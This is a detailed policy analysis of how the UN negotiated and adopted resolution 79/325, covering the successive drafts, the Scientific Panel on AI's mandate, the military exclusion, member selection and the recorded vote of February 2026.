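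According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the co-facilitators also removed the names of the three UN bodies that were to support the Panel: the ITU, UNESCO and the Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Oweke later wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that UN agencies compete for mandates and donors, and lobby governments to strengthen their own role. He said governments wanted the UN to handle logistics and stay out of the Panel's substance, and were unwilling to give the Panel's secretariat to the digital office. This is the account of a negotiator on one side, but it fits the change to the draft. The deletion also shows how far governments had moved from the Advisory Body's plan for a new, central AI office.

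Revision 2 drew objections from opposing sides. Global Partners Digital called it a "clear regression" because states now had the final say over appointments and outside groups had lost the Appointment Committee. On 17 June, Global Partners Digital reported that the G77 could not support the draft either. The G77 objected that it did too little for developing countries and for the primacy of states.

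### Concessions in Revision 3

The co-facilitators needed to bring the G77 back, and Revision 3, of 24 June, reflected that need. It provided for the Panel to update the Assembly up to twice a year, up from once in Revision 2. It added a paragraph on helping countries build AI capacity, which had been the bloc's first priority, and required donors' voluntary contributions to be public, as the bloc had asked. It also added open-source software, open AI models and access to high-performance computing to the topics for the Global Dialogue. Governments would negotiate a separate resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review, which would give the Dialogue the concrete result the G77 wanted.

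Revision 3 also limited the Panel to two members of any one nationality. Without a limit, the countries with the most AI researchers, above all the United States and China, could have filled many of the 40 seats on scientific merit. The United Kingdom later accepted the cap on the condition that nobody treat it as giving each country a slot or governments a right to designate members.

Other changes strengthened the Panel's independence or its capacity to work. Members could form working groups and consult outside experts, two powers that Revision 2 had left out. UN employees could not serve. Candidates again had to disclose their conflicts of interest. The zero draft had required this, but three weeks earlier the co-facilitators had reduced it to encouragement in Revision 2. The new rule covered the whole term, as the civil society letter had requested, but omitted the words "actual, potential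 and perceived", which Revision 2 had used to describe conflicts.

The exclusion of military AI developed over three drafts. The preamble of Revision 2 described the Global Digital Compact as covering the non-military domain. Revision 3 gave the resolution itself that focus, and Revision 4 extended the limit to all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Governments adopted that version, so those that wanted a narrow mandate fully prevailed on this point. At the adoption meeting, Russia drew attention to the limit and argued that other forums already dealt with military AI, above all the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Global Partners Digital had objected in June that many systems have both civilian and military uses, and that such a limit could put some with serious consequences for human rights beyond the Panel's reach. The Advisory Body had not proposed any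 such limit for its panel.

### Broken silence

On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), placed Revision 4 under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. Under this procedure, a draft counts as agreed unless a government objects before the deadline, which is called breaking silence. This is useful for ending a long negotiation because an unenthusiastic delegation has to decide whether it is willing to hold up everyone else.

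In Revision 4, the co-facilitators removed the instruction to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by member states. They also replaced the cap on members of the same nationality with a cap on members from the same employer or institution, so a country with a dozen strong universities could have had a dozen members. To partly offset this, the Secretary-General was to take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. Revision 4 also replaced the resolution planned in Revision 3 with a declaration on priorities for AI governance, which states would negotiate and companies and other groups could endorse.

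At least one government evidently objected to these parts of Revision 4, and the resolution that reached the Assembly in August changed them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restores due consideration for nominations from member states. It combines both caps, limiting the Panel to two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It also replaces the negotiated declaration with consultations, in which the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue will try to find "common understandings" among governments.

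States appear to have given up a formal negotiation on policy in exchange for regaining some influence over who sits on the Panel. That influence fits the G77's demands on nominations, so members of the bloc are the most plausible objectors to that part of Revision 4. Dropping the negotiation fits the position of the United States, which objected at the adoption meeting even to the weaker consultations, calling them unnecessary and a threat to frank discussion. The business group ICC and the digital rights group Global Partners Digital had also warned against turning the Dialogue into a negotiation.

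The drafts can be compared on the two questions that divided governments most:

| Text (2025) | Who chooses the experts | Regular link to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations, with a selection committee overseeing them | None specified beyond the Dialogue |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20, and the Assembly elects 40 | The elected Advisory Committee |
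| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half from states | A Plenary on AI, twice a year |
| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list, and the Assembly appoints | One Assembly session a year |
| Revision 3, 24 June | As in Revision 2, without "closed" and with at most two per nationality | Up to two sessions a year |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As in Revision 3, but with no reference to state nominations and a cap on affiliation only | Up to two sessions a year, with the Panel's co-chairs |
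| Resolution, 26 August | State nominations return, with caps on nationality and affiliation | As in Revision 4 |

### Adoption without a vote

The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft himself, and the Assembly adopted it without objection on 26 August. The speeches afterwards showed how much disagreement the lack of objection had hidden.

Argentina disassociated itself from the whole resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Compact is attached. The United States accepted most of the text but disassociated itself from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals. It described the Panel as a non-binding scientific process and rejected "efforts by global bodies to assert undue influence over AI governance". Mwaniki (2025) overstated the support for the resolution in *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN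 deal on AI governance*, reporting that all 193 member states had agreed unanimously. All 193 let the resolution pass, but at least Argentina did not support it.

Denmark, speaking for the EU, admitted that the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the EU was not entirely satisfied, though it had kept governments from approving or editing the Panel's reports. The United Kingdom regretted that states were adopting the text without full information about its cost. China welcomed both new bodies as part of a leading UN role in AI, and in the same speech promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization it had proposed a month earlier.

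The G77, speaking for developing countries, called the outcome balanced and forward-looking, but said that the bloc's flexibility should not be taken to mean it had abandoned its priorities. Iran endorsed that statement but, speaking for itself, regretted that the bloc's main demands had been "largely disregarded". It listed them: a plenary linking governments to the Panel, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and dedicated fellowships.

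Iran was mostly right about the text. It included no plenary or fellowship programme and only encouraged donors to pay for travel. A single round of consultations had replaced the Dialogue's negotiated outcome. But Iran understated what governments had gained on nominations. They could put forward candidates, the Secretary-General had to consider them, and the Assembly made the final decision on the list. The Advisory Body had offered states only the right to put forward candidates. Rahimi-Midani thought that Iran's wish for state control of the selection had quiet support elsewhere, and warned that political bargaining over members could damage the Panel before it published anything.

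Mwaniki quotes Kenya's UN ambassador, Ekitela Lokaale, as saying that ambassadors had to intervene "on many occasions" to break stalemates among the negotiators. Such negotiations tend to produce short texts, because it is easier to delete what a determined delegation dislikes than to rewrite it.

### The cost of a short text

Some of the co-facilitators' deletions were no great loss. The Advisory Committee would have raised the number of people with a claim on each report from 20 to 60, while leaving the authority of the extra 40 unclear. The Plenary on AI would have tied developing countries more closely to the Panel and perhaps made its findings harder to ignore, but it would also have given governments a permanent way to press the scientists between reports. The EU had the stronger argument on the Plenary, given that the Panel must publish every year.

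Later drafts also dropped provisions that hardly anyone had criticised in public. The elements paper included horizon scanning and early warnings, but the zero draft and all later versions left them out. The zero draft called for "timely and adaptive" work and Revision 1 for timely and responsive assessments, but from Revision 2 onwards there was no such requirement. AI's "capabilities" were also cut from the list of things to assess, leaving opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel can still issue a warning or study what new models can do, since it may publish thematic briefs whenever it thinks fit. But governments left speed to the Panel's discretion, although it had been one of the Advisory Body's main reasons for not copying the IPCC.

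The restriction to existing research is more serious. The G77 had wanted the Panel to commission studies because there is little evidence about AI in developing countries, and the co-facilitators' elements paper had at least allowed targeted research on capacity gaps. Under the resolution, the Panel can report that nobody has studied how a medical chatbot performs in a particular language, but it has no mandate to commission a study. Its global membership helps it choose questions and interpret evidence, but does not fill such gaps in the research.

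The final resolution also dropped the co-facilitators' sensible plan to stagger members' terms. Under the zero draft, the first Expert Committee would have served two years instead of three so that later appointments would overlap, and members could have served a second term. The resolution gives all 40 members the same three-year term and has no rule on renewal. Unless governments change this, all the terms will end together, and a new group may have to learn the work from the beginning.

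A less visible change removed a formal way for participants in the Global Dialogue to influence the Panel. In the zero draft and Revision 1, the Dialogue's chairs would pass participants' suggestions on to the Panel, which would have given a hospital association or a trade union a recognised, if modest, influence on the next report. Under the resolution, the Panel presents its report to the Dialogue, but its only formal duty to hear views is in its sessions with the General Assembly, where governments speak.

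From the zero draft to the resolution, the negotiators never wrote rules for outside review of the Panel's reports. Members had to commit to drafting and reviewing the reports. Governments gained no right to approve them, which protected the Panel's independence. But the IPCC's credibility also depends on review by outside experts. Governments fought over a plenary for five months, but they left the Panel to decide whether to have a similar review.

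## The mandate and reporting duties the General Assembly adopted

The first of the twelve numbered paragraphs in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 contains nearly all of the Panel's duties. It establishes the Panel "to promote scientific understanding" and lists five tasks: issue assessments, elect leaders, form working groups, update the Assembly, and present an annual report at the Global Dialogue. Paragraph 5 sets out how the Dialogue works, paragraph 9 concerns help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, and paragraph 12 provides for a review.

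| | Recommendation, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain |
| Outputs | An annual report, digests on the Sustainable Development Goals, and ad hoc reports on new risks and governance gaps | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, with thematic briefs if the Panel thinks them necessary |
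| Frequency | At least five publications a year | At least one publication a year |
| Audience | Scientists, governments and other UN processes, and the public | The Global Dialogue and the General Assembly |
| Leadership | A steering committee, with no mention of a chair | Two elected co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs |
| Lifetime | Three to five years at first | Three-year terms for members, and no end date for the Panel |
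| Review | By the Secretary-General, before any extension | By the General Assembly, if it chooses, at the session that opens in September 2027 |

### What the Panel may study

Governments removed capabilities and uncertainties from the Advisory Body's list of subjects and added "impacts".

Dropping capabilities from the mandate has had almost no practical effect, because assessing AI's risks requires studying its capabilities. For example, nobody can judge whether AI makes cyberattacks easier without knowing how well it finds flaws in software. The Panel assigned one of its seven working groups to study the science of AI and its likely development, and none of the governments that spoke at the Assembly in June 2026 objected. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the Panel's subject as AI's capabilities, opportunities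 and risks.

The omission of "uncertainties" could matter more. The Advisory Body had also asked the panel to identify where scientists agree and where they need to do more research, and the resolution includes neither task. The current members do both anyway. They take their mandate to include recording scientific disagreements, and their report has a section on gaps in the evidence. But later members could stop without breaching the resolution.

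The word "impacts" gives the Panel a clear basis for studying jobs, schools, the environment and much else. It also favours effects that have already happened, which are slow to measure. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the June session, records Yoshua Bengio's explanation of the problem. Researchers need months or years to study an effect and publish the results, and companies deploy AI at scale without waiting for them. Since the Panel may only use existing research, a report confined to measured impacts would mostly describe older systems. Bengio thought the world's collective blind spot was the different directions the technology could take, which is close to the subject that governments deleted.

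### One report, with briefs if the Panel wants them

Under paragraph 1, the Panel's assessments consist of one annual summary report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Read literally, the briefs are part of the annual report. The United Nations, in its FAQ, and the Panel both treat them as separate publications. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) also treats them as separate, since it mentions briefs as a way to keep up with AI between annual reports. This reading is more useful because it lets the Panel publish assessments more than once a year.

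The term "summary report" is also unusual, because the Assembly did not require a longer assessment for it to summarize. The IPCC's summaries condense much longer reports, whose chapters readers can check. Requiring only a summary makes a yearly schedule more realistic for 40 part-time experts, but it leaves them less room to explain how they weighed conflicting studies.

The resolution's biggest cut to the Advisory Body's plan was guaranteed coverage of AI's benefits. Under that plan, at least four of the five yearly publications would have covered uses of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. The resolution mentions those goals only in connection with the Global Dialogue, so any coverage of benefits now has to share space with risks in the Panel's one report. Several governments raised this in June. India asked the Panel to pay equal attention to how developing countries could benefit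 from AI, and Morocco wanted to hear what AI does for development as well as its risks. Russia said the work should focus mainly on the interests of the "global majority" and on faster progress towards the goals.

Paragraph 9 makes up for only a little of this and gives the Panel no extra task. In it, the Assembly stressed that the Panel's work would inform efforts to build countries' AI capacity, and encouraged UN agencies, within their existing mandates and resources, to take that work into account in their own research and assistance.

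The Advisory Body's third kind of publication, the ad hoc report on a new risk, became the thematic brief. The Panel issues briefs "as it deems necessary", so no government can order or forbid one, but the Panel also has no duty to warn anyone. The FAQ calls the Panel an "early-warning system", though the resolution does not. The Panel's members will have to find the time to serve as one. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The resolution sets no standard of review for either.

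The reporting cycle has already proved flexible. Paragraph 5 makes a presentation of the annual report part of every Global Dialogue, but the Panel's members had less than five months between their appointment and the first Dialogue, and they produced a preliminary report instead. In its press release of 1 July, the United Nations (2026) promised the first comprehensive report for 2027, although its FAQ had announced an "inaugural annual report" for July 2026. The second Dialogue is due in May 2027, which gives the Panel about ten months between the two meetings to produce its first full assessment.

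### Standards and governance gaps

The Assembly left out of the panel's mandate the work on technical standards, definitions of openness and governance gaps that the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had proposed. It made open-source software and open models a topic for the Global Dialogue, where governments, companies and others can discuss them without having to agree on a definition.

The Panel therefore lost two direct ways for its findings to shape the rules that engineers and companies follow, but it can still study governance. One of its working groups covers management practices, capacity-building and reliability. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told the Assembly that members had discussed a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. South Korea asked for a similar account of where existing frameworks still work and where new problems remain.

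The *Preliminary Report* already contains findings of this kind. It says that dozens of ethical and human rights instruments for AI are in use but rarely measure their real-world effectiveness, and it calls the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI "embryonic". Both findings effectively identify governance gaps. In practice, though, the Panel now has to argue from evidence about whether a rule or institution works, whereas the Advisory Body's wording would have let it start from a view of what good governance requires.

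### Presenting the report at the Global Dialogue

The Panel must present at the Dialogue, which gives it a regular audience of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Ressa described the member states and the Dialogue as the Panel's primary audience, and said that its members also kept the public in mind. The resolution gives no special place to the scientific community, which the Advisory Body had listed first, or to the Advisory Body's hope that a panel would encourage more AI research at public institutions.

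Governments do not have to respond to the report. Paragraph 5 provides for a presentation and thematic discussions, but does not require the discussions to address the Panel's findings. The Dialogue's co-chairs choose its topics. The Advisory Body had wanted the panel's yearly survey of risks to help set the agenda.

The programme in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* set aside one hour for the report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva. The Panel's co-chairs were to speak first, followed by brief reflections from other members, governments and interested groups. El Salvador, which co-chaired the Dialogue with Estonia, said in June that the two were also looking for ways to bring the Panel's expertise into the thematic discussions. South Korea had asked to see the report beforehand so that delegations could prepare. The resolution sets no minimum notice for publishing the report, and the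 Panel published it on 1 July, five days before the meeting.

Paragraph 8 has a similar gap. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments on priorities for AI governance, taking into account summaries of the earlier Dialogues and contributions from "other stakeholders", but the list omits the Panel's report. The co-chairs can still use the report, and the UN expects the Panel's work to feed into the 2027 review. However, a government that wants to keep the science out of these consultations could cite the omission.

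### Does hearing governments' views give them influence?

Paragraph 1 also provides for the Panel to update the Assembly "up to twice a year to hear views", through a dialogue with the Panel's co-chairs. It sets no minimum number of updates. The Advisory Body had proposed nothing similar. Developing countries had sought a link through which governments would give the Panel guidance on administration and governance, and these sessions are what remains of it.

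The first session took place on 19 June 2026. Four blocs and about 30 individual countries spoke, with a limit of five minutes for a bloc and three for a country. Bengio and Ressa answered in two rounds. They could not cover everything, and the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, suggested that they answer some questions in writing. The resolution does not require the Panel to reply to comments or explain how it handled them, which IPCC authors must do.

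Governments had little chance to affect the text of the first report, because publication was only 12 days away and the co-chairs gave them an outline rather than a draft. Their requests also conflicted. The G77, the bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China wanted practical and effective ones. India belongs to the G77 and endorsed its statement, but warned the Panel against prescribing policy. Switzerland also said that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's job. Bengio replied that the Panel would make none. This public refusal of a request from the Assembly's largest bloc is reasonable evidence that the Panel can hear governments' views without following them.

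Influence over topics is more plausible. The EU suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including labour markets, education, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on children. Ressa then listed briefs that the members had discussed, and two of their subjects, children and the environment, were also on the EU's list. The Panel had been considering both before the EU spoke, so the overlap does not show that the EU had any effect. A better test will be whether the Panel takes up the rest of the EU's list, or the requests from poorer countries for work on financing and technology transfer. Some response of that kind would be healthy, because few governments would read the work of a panel that ignored what they needed to know.

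The risk to the Panel's independence comes from the Assembly's other powers. The governments that give their views in these sessions also appoint the members and may decide in 2027 whether the Panel's terms continue. This gives more weight to India's call for "strict adherence" to the mandate and Russia's for a politically neutral text. Members could avoid a subject to protect the Panel, without any government having to edit a report. Ressa told the Assembly that she welcomed interest in the Panel's work but distinguished it from interference. The sessions make some of the pressure visible, because governments have to make their requests in front of each other. But the resolution has no rule on private contact between governments and members, where a request to soften a finding would be much harder to detect.

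### Two co-chairs and no steering committee

The Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country, and may add up to three vice-chairs, taking account of geography and gender. They chose Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, which meets the rule and gives the Panel one male and one female co-chair. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists no vice-chairs.

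Neither developed nor developing countries can hold both co-chair posts, so each group has some assurance that the other will not control the agenda. The drawback is that the two best-qualified candidates might come from the same group. The resolution does not specify how to classify a country whose status is in dispute, how long the co-chairs serve, or what happens if they disagree. The only task it assigns specifically to the co-chairs is the dialogue with the Assembly.

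Governments gave the Panel no counterpart to the Advisory Body's steering committee, through which they or UN agencies might have directed the experts. The Panel sets its own research agenda and reviews its own drafts.

Some of the committee's work still needed doing, so after a meeting in Madrid in April 2026, the members formed a small group with at least one volunteer from each working group. It met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions and coordinate the drafts, and any Panel member could attend. This group is close to the harmless version of the Advisory Body's committee, one made up of the experts themselves. But no one outside the Panel is responsible for checking whether its choice of topics is balanced, which was part of what the Advisory Body intended the committee to do.

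### A review halfway through the first term

Members of the Panel serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. If the review takes place that autumn, members will have served 19 to 22 months of their 36-month terms. Governments will judge the Panel on a preliminary report, one full annual report and any briefs it has published by then.

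Under paragraph 12, the continuation of the Panel's terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" during the review, so the Assembly does not have to decide anything. It could confirm, change or end the terms, but it could do that without paragraph 12 because it can amend its own resolutions at any time. The paragraph's main effect is to set a date when governments will expect to discuss the matter.

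If the General Assembly makes no decision, the Panel will probably continue, since the resolution has no expiry date and the UN describes the Panel as a standing mechanism. However, the resolution asks the Secretary-General to run an open call for 40 members and contains no explicit instruction to repeat it. The Assembly would probably have to act before February 2029, or at least agree that the same procedure applies again, to avoid leaving the Panel without members.

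Under the Advisory Body's plan, the Secretary-General would have decided whether to extend the panel after it had produced at least three annual reports. For a panel appointed in February 2026, that decision would have come between early 2029 and early 2031. The review would have been left to a single official, whose office was also to support the panel.

A review by the Assembly has more legitimacy, because all 193 member states take part and they created the Panel. It also lets them fix defects early, such as all 40 terms ending on the same day. But the review comes too soon to judge a scientific body fairly, and it will take place alongside wider negotiations on digital policy, where a state could offer to support the Panel in return for a concession on something else. The Panel's members also know that an unwelcome finding in the 2027 report would reach governments only months before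 the review. The Advisory Body proposed a less legitimate reviewer, but its later date was better for the Panel's independence.

### A civilian model with military uses

The UN General Assembly put the military exclusion in the resolution's preamble, which precedes the numbered decisions. The exclusion limits both the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian matters and rules out AI "for military purposes". Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel's mandate clearly required it to avoid military applications. A lawyer might argue that a preamble only helps to interpret the decisions that follow it, but the Panel has not made that argument.

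The difficult cases involve technology with both civilian and military users. Suppose a company builds a model to write and repair software, and it proves very good at finding flaws that an attacker could exploit. A hospital could use it to secure patient records, a criminal gang to steal them, and an army to shut down an enemy's power grid. If the Panel had to avoid every technology of military importance, it could say almost nothing about advanced AI. If only military uses are off limits, it can study the model and how hospitals and criminals use it, but not how armies do.

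Bengio described the second approach in June, just after Russia had asked for work that was "purely" non-military. He said the Panel had not covered issues that were really about military applications, but could examine how AI's ability to help with cyberattacks also raises the danger of crime and terrorism. Ressa later told reporters that the report included a box on Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic and known for its hacking ability. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, confirms that the report does not address military applications.

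This reading is sensible, but it leaves a gap in the assessment of risk. The Panel cannot assess how armed forces might use a model's ability to break into computer systems, or whether AI makes a conflict between states more likely to escalate. Its account of cyber risk will therefore omit some of the best-equipped attackers. Defence ministries will still learn something from the Panel's work, because a test of how often a model breaks into a computer system is equally informative about criminals and soldiers. The resolution also does not define "military", so an intelligence agency that reports to a civilian minister could fall inside or outside the Panel's mandate, as could a diagnostic system in an army hospital.

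### A finding that points to one policy

In June, the EU and the United Kingdom both asked what the Panel would do if its evidence clearly showed that governments should act. Bengio answered that recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel and make it harder for members to stick to the facts. His answer explains the limit on recommendations, but not how the Panel should write up such a finding.

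At a press briefing on 1 July, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before their release. Both co-chairs said that this was not the Panel's role, and Ressa added that a report without prescriptions was usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the UN's automatic transcript.

Evidence alone seldom settles a question like Elizondo's. The Panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. Deciding whether to require tests before release also depends on whether the tests would detect the dangerous behaviour, what they would cost, and how much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. The Panel can investigate the first two, which are questions of fact, but governments have to answer the third because it depends on what a society values.

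The Panel can therefore compare policies, including doing nothing, and estimate what each would achieve, without prescribing any of them. It can also make conditional statements, for example that if governments want to detect a certain kind of failure before release, one test works and another does not. When almost everyone shares the goal, as with preventing the sexual abuse of children, such a statement will sound like a recommendation, but it still complies with the mandate if the Panel reports the evidence for the alternatives just as fully.

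The *Preliminary Report* is less careful than this in places. According to its executive summary, gaining AI's benefits for people safely "requires dedicated investments and policies to incentivize equitable access". This is advice phrased as a factual claim, although it is too general to commit a government to any particular law or budget. The Panel risks avoiding controversial specifics while endorsing broad aims that few governments would openly oppose. Policymakers would learn more from a report that left out such appeals and compared actual policies in detail.

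The resolution requires a non-prescriptive report but has no rule on what members may say in their own names, so the co-chairs' public remarks are harder to control than the report. Ressa told the Assembly that the window to act was open and that the Panel was asking governments to act. At the press briefing, she said she was speaking "not as a panel chair" when she urged journalists to take the matter to the public if governments failed to act. Her listeners may not distinguish between the two roles, and a government that wanted to narrow the mandate in 2027 could quote her remarks as evidence that the Panel had exceeded it.

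## How the 40 members were nominated, selected and appointed

Governments cannot edit the Panel's reports, so their best chance of influencing the findings is to influence who writes them. Under paragraphs 2 and 3 of resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them.

### The selection rule

The UN General Assembly required the Secretary-General to publish his selection criteria and to choose people for their "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields. He must consider states' nominees and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, but none of them is guaranteed a seat. He cannot exceed the caps on members who share a nationality or affiliation, and he cannot appoint UN employees.

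| | Recommendation, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 to 50 members | 40 members |
| Candidates | States nominate people, and individuals nominate themselves | An open call, with "due consideration" to states' nominees |
| Who chooses | Not stated | The Secretary-General recommends, and the Assembly appoints |
| Balance | Region and gender, with a range of disciplines | The same, plus levels of technological development |
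| Cap | None | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| UN staff | No rule | Excluded |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | Full disclosure, before appointment and throughout the term |

The final process kept the Advisory Body's mix of state nominations and self-nominations almost unchanged, and 40 members is the midpoint of the range it proposed. The most important addition is that the General Assembly appoints the members, which governments agreed on after dropping two versions of a selection committee. Appointment by the Assembly gives the members a mandate from the whole UN, but it also gives every government a chance to object to them in public.

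The cap of two members per affiliation is less strict than it appears. The Assembly did not define "affiliation", and many scientists hold several posts. Going by the UN's official biographies, Princeton University and ETH Zurich have each reached the limit. But the cap applies to each institution separately, so it does not restrict how many members come from one industry. Four technology companies could have held eight seats under the rule.

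### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

Guterres accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) listed fields from robotics and language models to agriculture, ethics and international law. The position was unpaid, and candidates had to submit an online form and a résumé of up to three pages, in English. Those conditions probably favoured academics, who mostly publish in English and can often do outside service as part of a salaried job.

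Anyone who did not send both the form and the résumé was ineligible, and the call made no exception for governments' nominees. A state's nomination therefore seems to have endorsed an individual application rather than provided a separate route onto the Panel.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. According to Newsday (2026), Guterres said he selected the members after an independent review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Negotiators had deleted the names of all three bodies from the draft resolution in June 2025, and all three now provide staff for the Panel's secretariat. Their review was independent of governments but not of the UN, since the digital office is part of the Secretariat, which Guterres heads.

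IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. Governments then had eight days to study it before the Assembly met.

Outsiders can check very little of what happened between the closing date and the announcement. In its FAQ, the United Nations repeats the criteria and gives the total number of applications, but does not break them down by country, gender or profession. It also does not explain how reviewers scored candidates, how many candidates governments had nominated, or how many of those nominees reached the final list. Readers therefore cannot tell from the FAQ whether "due consideration" decided many of the seats or few.

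### Regions, employers and disciplines

The members hold 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and every other country on the list has one. There are 19 women and 21 men.

The split by region is less even. The table below sorts the United Nations list by the UN's five regional groups, using the group sizes that the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave in 2024. It counts the United States, Israel and Türkiye in the Western group. The last column shows how many seats each group would have if seats were proportional to its number of member states.

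| Regional group | Member states | Panel members | Proportional number of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 15 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 11 |
| African | 54 | 8 | 11 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 3 | 5 |

The Western group has two and a half times its proportional number of members, and every other group has fewer than its proportional number. But the resolution requires expertise as well as balance, and a few rich countries employ a large share of the world's AI researchers. Choosing members on research records alone would probably have produced a more lopsided list. Governments had considered a stricter approach in March 2025, in a zero draft that gave each region eight of the 40 seats on an elected committee.

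The members are also less widely spread than their nationalities suggest. Seven members from outside the Western group work mainly at universities inside it, including four of the eight Africans, who work in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States. So at least 22 of the 40 work mainly for Western institutions. Researchers who have moved abroad do not face the same shortages of computing power and money as colleagues who stayed, though they may still know conditions at home well. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

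Twenty-eight members work mainly at universities, seven at companies and three at public research organisations. The other two are Ressa, of the news site Rappler, and Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of the health non-profit PATH. Among the academics, Tuka Alhanai, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski have each co-founded a company.

About 32 of the 40 are specialists in computer science, AI or data science. The other eight are two physicists, a philosopher, a physician, an economist, a journalist, a scholar of children's digital rights and a specialist in AI governance. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel included philosophers, doctors and economists, but judging by the biographies, it has only one of each. Several of the computer scientists, including Hoda Heidari and Aleksandra Korolova, study AI's effects on society. But a single economist gives the Panel little expertise for its working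 group on jobs, productivity and development, which will have to rely on informal advice from outside experts.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, as it did for two places on a UN inspection body at the same meeting, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

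The other 72 member states did not take part in the vote. Small delegations miss many Assembly votes, so their absence is not evidence of opposition. Argentina, which had disassociated itself from the whole resolution in August, neither voted against the list nor abstained. The UN's meeting summary does not include a reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the organisation should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to Newsday, she also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it preferred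 to work with "like-minded nations". She objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

The charge of overreach is the weakest part of this case. The Panel cannot regulate or even recommend policy, and the United States itself described it in August as a non-binding scientific process. A more persuasive, narrower objection is that the Panel reports to a meeting on AI governance, where governments that want international rules can cite its findings. The Spanish representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, lent weight to this concern when he defended the Panel by saying that AI required "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", which is an argument for common rules more than for a scientific assessment.

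Few of the Panel's members come from authoritarian countries. It has two members from China, one from Russia, and one from Iran who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Besides the two Americans, eight members of other nationalities have their main posts at American universities or companies. However, because the Panel tries to reach consensus, a few determined members could soften a finding on state surveillance, for example. In June, Ressa told the United Nations General Assembly that getting 40 scientists to agree pushes a text towards the centre. She said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part and that members had agreed easily on most issues, though as a co-chair she has an interest in saying so.

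Lovelace's complaint about transparency is the best supported. The UN published the selection criteria and the final list of members, but almost nothing about how it made the selection.

Most other speakers defended the Panel without answering each American point. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, welcomed the list, credited Guterres with ensuring broad geographical representation, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Mexico also regretted the call for a vote and praised the balance of disciplines and regions. China asked the Panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue", and Iran said developing countries must be heard.

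Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, and called on the members to protect the Panel's independence. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. This was a more useful answer to the American complaint than praise for the list, because the selection was over but the members could still be open about their work.

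### Why governments voted in February but not in August

Less than six months earlier, the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. It was willing to stand alone at that same August meeting, where it demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States evidently found the AI text more tolerable, or at least not worth losing a vote over.

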